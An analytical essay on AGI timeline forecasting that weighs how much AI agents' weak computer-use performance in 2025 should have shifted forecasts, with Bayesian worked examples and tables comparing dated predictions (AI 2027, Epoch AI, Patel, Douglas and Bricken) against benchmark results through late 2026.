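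Epoch AI's trial on its own employees' work was less encouraging, since no model met the standard Epoch sets for its staff. The two results are compatible because a model can improve greatly at unscored work and still fall short of a particular employer's standard.

Wiblin (2026) calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. He describes attempts to measure it with simulated vending-machine businesses, AI agents that organize live events, and a real café and shop run by AI managers. These experiments involve staff, suppliers and government paperwork, which short desktop tasks leave out.

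He also recounts that Karpathy called agents' work "slop" in October 2025 but was describing agents as "alien tools" two months later. Karpathy was talking about programming, where scored practice was already plentiful, so his change of view doesn't help much in deciding whether the skill had spread beyond programming.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu proposed a more demanding test. An AI would download a game released after its training, with no guides available online, and play it to the end. The result would be easy to check, but developers could not have trained the AI on that game. If the AI had practised on thousands of other games, a win would not show whether its skill extended to office work.

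## How much should the gap have lengthened AGI timelines?

The 2025 gap was a reason to lengthen an AGI timeline only if the timeline depended on computer use. Some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research first, mostly by writing code, and then to improve very quickly at everything else. Weak interface skills would hardly delay that. Others expect AI to transform the economy by taking over office work one job after another, which weak interface skills would delay a great deal.

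### Two routes to transformative AI

Suppose AI can't use graphical interfaces but does all other work 20 times as fast as people. An AI researcher who spends 5% of their time in graphical interfaces would finish a 100-day project in 9.75 days, with five days in those interfaces and 4.75 on everything else. An office clerk who spends half the day in menus and forms would need 52.5 days to finish 100 days of work. AI would make the researcher about ten times as fast but the clerk less than twice as fast. These percentages are only illustrative, and research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster programming does not supply.

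Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast relies on automated research. Replying to Patel in June 2025, he treated doing a small business's taxes as roughly equivalent to his own milestone, the superhuman coder. He said the two might differ, perhaps as much as month-long projects differ from week-long ones, but he expected AI to get from one to the other in less than a year. Going from a week to a month takes about two doublings in task length, or eight months at the rate METR measured for software that summer.

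His argument does not require AI to master office work first. In *AI 2027*, developers train their model further every week, and later every day, on new data that includes more and more real work. By the middle of 2027, they replace this makeshift method with a better one. On this view, later research would fix agents' trouble with menus, so that trouble is weak evidence about when the acceleration will start.

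Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also replied to Patel. His median date for when AI's effects would become extreme was about 2032, the same as Patel's even-odds date for AI learning on the job like a person. Greenblatt agreed that AI would not automate office work on a massive scale without further progress. But he thought reinforcement learning could come to resemble how people learn at work, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI was worse than people at judging its own work and needed more examples to learn from, but Greenblatt considered both differences of degree, and both were shrinking.

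Greenblatt also doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle in most useful work. In software, agents could not match people who had three hours for a task, and he attributed this to poor agency or confusion. He expected AI to automate AI research completely before it could learn from as few examples as the best people do, partly because a model that learned as efficiently as a person would almost immediately become far more capable than any human. A human lifetime of learning uses perhaps 3 × 10²³ computer operations, and developers would soon train models with 10²⁷, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes.

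In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published two months later, Greenblatt (2025) judged the year's progress by software tasks. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. He had thought very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. A forecaster who reasons this way could reasonably lengthen their timeline because of GPT-5 and still ignore a disappointing OSWorld score.

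### When the forecast depends on office work

Trenton Bricken made a forecast of the other kind, telling Patel that even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on office tasks to automate white-collar jobs within five years. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. Many of these jobs involve email, spreadsheets and internal websites, so a forecast like Bricken's should have moved considerably later when agents proved unable to use them reliably.

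Computer use was only one of several obstacles to automation. In the 2025 essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Epoch AI asked why models with time horizons of about an hour had not automated ten-minute jobs such as answering email. Part of the answer was that METR had measured those horizons mainly on software tasks. On OSWorld's two-minute tasks, the best agent scored only 42.5%. Other domains gave results that were equally misleading in the opposite direction. Tamay Besiroglu noted that a similar analysis of chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days.

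The answer also depended on reliability, because agents' time horizons shrink when a higher success rate is required. Epoch AI thinks many real jobs need a success rate of at least 95%, though in its essay it is less sure which standard is right.

Epoch AI's remaining reason was that real tasks depend on context that AI often lacks. The essay explains why AI could not have answered several emails its writer had received. One was about a possible job, and a reply depended on whether he wanted it and when he was free. Another followed up on a conversation that the AI had no record of. Giving the AI access to his calendar would be easy, but to supply the rest, a company might have to record its staff's conversations, which would raise privacy problems.

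A perfect computer-use agent would still lack this context. Forecasters who already expected reliability and context to hold back office automation for many years therefore had less reason to lengthen their timelines when agents clicked badly, or to shorten them when the clicking improved.

### A worked example

The size of the update also depends on how surprising the evidence was. Take two hypotheses. If gains are general, training on mathematics and code makes models better at most intellectual work. If gains are confined, models improve only where developers have built plenty of scored practice. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds, and thinks that the 2025 gap had a probability of 0.5 if gains are general and 0.9 if they are confined. Bayes' theorem then gives

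P(confined, given the gap) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

The gap raises the probability of "confined" from 50% to 64%. The increase is modest because a gap was quite likely under both hypotheses. Even if models' reasoning skill were general, developers would still have faced a shortage of recorded computer use, and long rollouts would still have been expensive.

In 2026, agents passed the human score on short desktop tasks and improved quickly on longer ones. Suppose this catch-up had a probability of 0.7 if gains are general and 0.2 if they are confined. The probability of "confined" then falls from 64% to about 34%, because its odds of 1.8 to 1 are multiplied by 0.2/0.7, giving about 0.51 to 1. With 0.5 in place of 0.2, the probability falls only to 56%, and the forecaster remains more sceptical than at the start. A value of about 0.39 would return the forecaster to the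 starting probability of 50%.

People who accept all the other numbers can still disagree about this one, because it depends on how well AI companies' agents could have done without any general skill. Someone who expected the RL environments that Patel described in December 2025 to raise scores on short tasks could reasonably choose 0.5 or more. The case for 0.2 is that office software is so varied that narrow practice should have left agents unable to do many tasks, and that the reasons for doubt Patel gave in June 2025 implied slow progress.

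In Jin and colleagues' tests in newly made applications, GPT-5.4 matched its OSWorld score but EvoCUA-8B did not, so the low figure looks more reasonable for some of the leading models than for small specialized ones. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much GPT-5.4 had been trained on similar software.

To turn these probabilities into years, suppose "confined" would delay transformative AI by ten years if AI has to take over office work, but by only one year if AI can automate its own research. The expected change in a timeline is the change in probability multiplied by the delay. The table shows each change relative to the starting even odds.

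| Evidence so far | Probability of "confined" | Change if office work is the route | Change if AI research is the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap of 2025 | 64% | 17 months later | 2 months later |
| The gap, then a catch-up with probability 0.2 if confined | 34% | 19 months earlier | 2 months earlier |
| The gap, then a catch-up with probability 0.5 if confined | 56% | 8 months later | 1 month later |

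With these numbers, the gap justified lengthening an office-work timeline by about a year and a half and a research timeline by almost nothing. A larger delay would change the results in proportion. The one-year figure for research is also disputable, because research may involve much work that nobody can score.

### How the dated forecasts turned out

Several forecasters had put numbers or dates on computer use, so their expectations can be compared with events.

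| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, around the start of 2025 | 60% on OSWorld by the end of 2025 (median answer) | 72.6% |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025 | 45.2% in mid-July, on the original test |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Above 85% on OSWorld by the end of 2025 | 72.6%, with 86.0% on the official list by August 2026 |
| Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, 2025 | Reliable computer-use agents, able to do a user's taxes, by the end of 2026 | No public demonstration of the whole job by early December 2026 |
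| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds of AI doing a small business's taxes by 2028 | Open |

The clearest early missed forecast was in *AI 2027*. When the scenario came out, the best score was Operator's 38%, so agents had to gain 27 points in a few months to meet the mid-2025 forecast. The post *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) found in mid-July that they had gained seven. It suggested that the scenario's timeline might run at half speed, which would move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August, and accepted that the results should lengthen timelines slightly, but thought a few early data points could not justify much more than that.

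The delay was short. *Checking in on AI-2027* argues that agents reached the August figures in September, though it uses scores from the repaired version of OSWorld and the forecast referred to the original. The article also cites an above-forecast score from Agent S3 running GPT-5, but that system chose the best of ten attempts, so the score overstates what a single attempt would achieve.

Coding progress also fell short of the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by the scenario's own team, calls progress on SWE-Bench Verified "surprisingly slow". The team had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Coding agents made about a fifth of the predicted gain, and computer-use agents had made about a quarter of theirs by mid-July. Because the scenario was too optimistic about both, the missed OSWorld forecast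 is poor evidence of a problem specific to computer use.

The team found that measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The team's qualitative predictions did better, including one that computer-using agents would "struggle to get widespread usage" in 2025. If the same pace continued, the takeoff the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. When the team allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was now 2029. The indicators the team planned to watch most closely included AI's effect on research speed, company revenues and coding time horizons, which suit a forecast based on automated research.

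AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, surveyed 421 people about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results. The group was mostly confident of short timelines, but it underestimated progress in computer use and overestimated progress in coding. OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, stood at 24.5% when the survey began. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, almost 13 points too low. For SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the median forecast was 88%, seven points too high.

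The final OSWorld score of 72.6% was also just above the human score of 72.36%, so the best system had matched human performance by the end of 2025, slightly before Claude Opus 4.6 did. The July repairs changed most of the tasks and may account for some of the unexpected gain. Many of the cautious forecasters had expected OSWorld to require visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI considers that argument overstated, because agents can do much of the test without the graphical interface.

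Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They predicted scores on the survey's five benchmarks about as accurately as the respondents who gave later dates. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean for real work. Ege Erdil, for example, has long timelines mainly because he considers benchmarks a poor guide to automation. A surprising OSWorld result should change his timelines less than those of someone who treats the benchmark as a sample of office work.

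Expert opinion shifted sharply soon after the survey closed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism in 2025, then a sudden wave of predictions in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent. Computer-use agents passed the human score on OSWorld at about the same time. But the predictions were about AI research, so improvements in coding alone could have caused the shift.

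### Two forecasts about taxes

Douglas and Bricken's deadline was less than four weeks away on 5 December 2026. The nearest public evidence is a demonstration called "Filling in a Form 1040", listed on OpenAI's September launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Form 1040 is the main US tax return for individuals and the form Patel mentions in his account of the forecast.

Filling in the form is one of the last steps of the job that Douglas and Bricken described. OpenAI does not mention the search for records, the requests for missing invoices, the decisions about business expenses or the final submission. The search and the decisions require the agent to find facts that the instructions leave out, as do the parts of OSWorld 2.0 on which agents did worst.

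A single demonstration also cannot show that an agent is reliable, because an agent that fails half the time can still produce a perfect recording on its second try. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row on representative tax returns. OpenAI's broader evidence is its partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and a taxpayer could not safely file a return with a quarter of the requirements unmet.

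Other companies have automated different pieces of tax work. OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra* describes a test by Basis, a start-up that builds agents for accountants, in which GPT-6 Astra finished a 50-tab tax workbook in half the time that GPT-5.6 Sol took. This is weak evidence about how the work compares with an accountant's, because it is a customer's account on the supplier's own site and the baseline is an older model. Neowin's *Perplexity Computer can now draft IRS returns and audit tax professionals* reports on a product that drafts federal returns on the official forms. The user still has to check the draft, and its quality depends on which records the agent received.

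OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was much more confident. He said in a briefing that computer use had "crossed the qualitative threshold" and become accurate, efficient and reliable (quoted in Kim, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential*). Forlini called the demonstration shown to reporters seamless "albeit staged", and noted that computer use was still not a mainstream part of most people's work (2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Given the high failure rates on OSWorld 2.0, Douglas and Bricken's forecast will probably prove too early, though agents can now do much more of the job than in 2025.

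The demonstration does not count against Patel's forecast. He wrote in June 2025 that he expected impressive computer-use demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, and he compared them to GPT-3, which was striking but not very practical. His even bet was on AI doing a complete job as well as a competent general manager could in a week.

The time horizons estimated earlier give a rough check on Patel's date. Claude Fable 5.1 had a computer-use horizon of about 65 minutes in the late summer of 2026. A 40-hour job is 37 times as long, or 5.2 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every four to five months, agents will complete half of such jobs between the middle and the end of 2028. On METR's curve, 80% success would take another nine to twelve months. The estimate could easily be wrong by a year or more. Agents could also manage the job sooner, because a manager may spend much of that week waiting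 for replies rather than working. Still, the rapid progress of 2026 does not make Patel's bet look too cautious.

### Patel's new forecast

Patel has since moved his forecast for superintelligence much earlier, without concluding that agents can do office jobs. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next paradigm*, he still asked why progress on computer use had been so slow when its results were so easy to verify. For instance, it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item or submitted a tax return. He argued that "grindability", or how easily a model can practise a task over and over, matters as much as verifiability.

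In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said it was most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics changed his mind. AI had gone from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, although it still showed little ability to ask deep new questions. Patel argues that this limitation matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while an AI company mainly wants a training method that works.

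He also cites evidence that the acceleration has begun. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its own use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

None of this evidence concerns menus and forms. Eleven days later, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current AI was worse than people at almost everything. He said of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He expects automated AI researchers to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, and general ability to follow. In December 2025 he had rejected a similar argument as implausible. His timeline has shortened because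 it now relies on automated research, while his low opinion of AI as an employee has hardly changed.

Critics doubt that AI research is as easy to score as Patel's argument requires. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that recent improvements in training data came mainly from better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

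In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that models will become superhuman engineers within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, automated research would speed up the existing kind of progress, but models would still have to learn office skills by practising office work.

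A similar doubt came up in September, when Patel recorded *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. According to 张's summary in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought AI might surpass the best experts at all cognitive work on a computer in three to four years. Asked why an explosion might not have happened by 2036, Millidge suggested that AI could excel on every benchmark and still fail to transfer from simulation to the real world. This extends the sceptics' worry about computer use to AI as a whole. If it is correct, the one-year delay assumed for research in the worked example is too short, and the gap of 2025 should have moved research-based forecasts by more than two months.

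The remaining disagreement is smaller than it was in 2025. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, whereas his 2025 essay gave roughly 2045 for automating remote work alone. For 2027, he predicted AI that could beat any video game on Steam, which is close to the test his co-founder Besiroglu had proposed for distinguishing general skill from practice.
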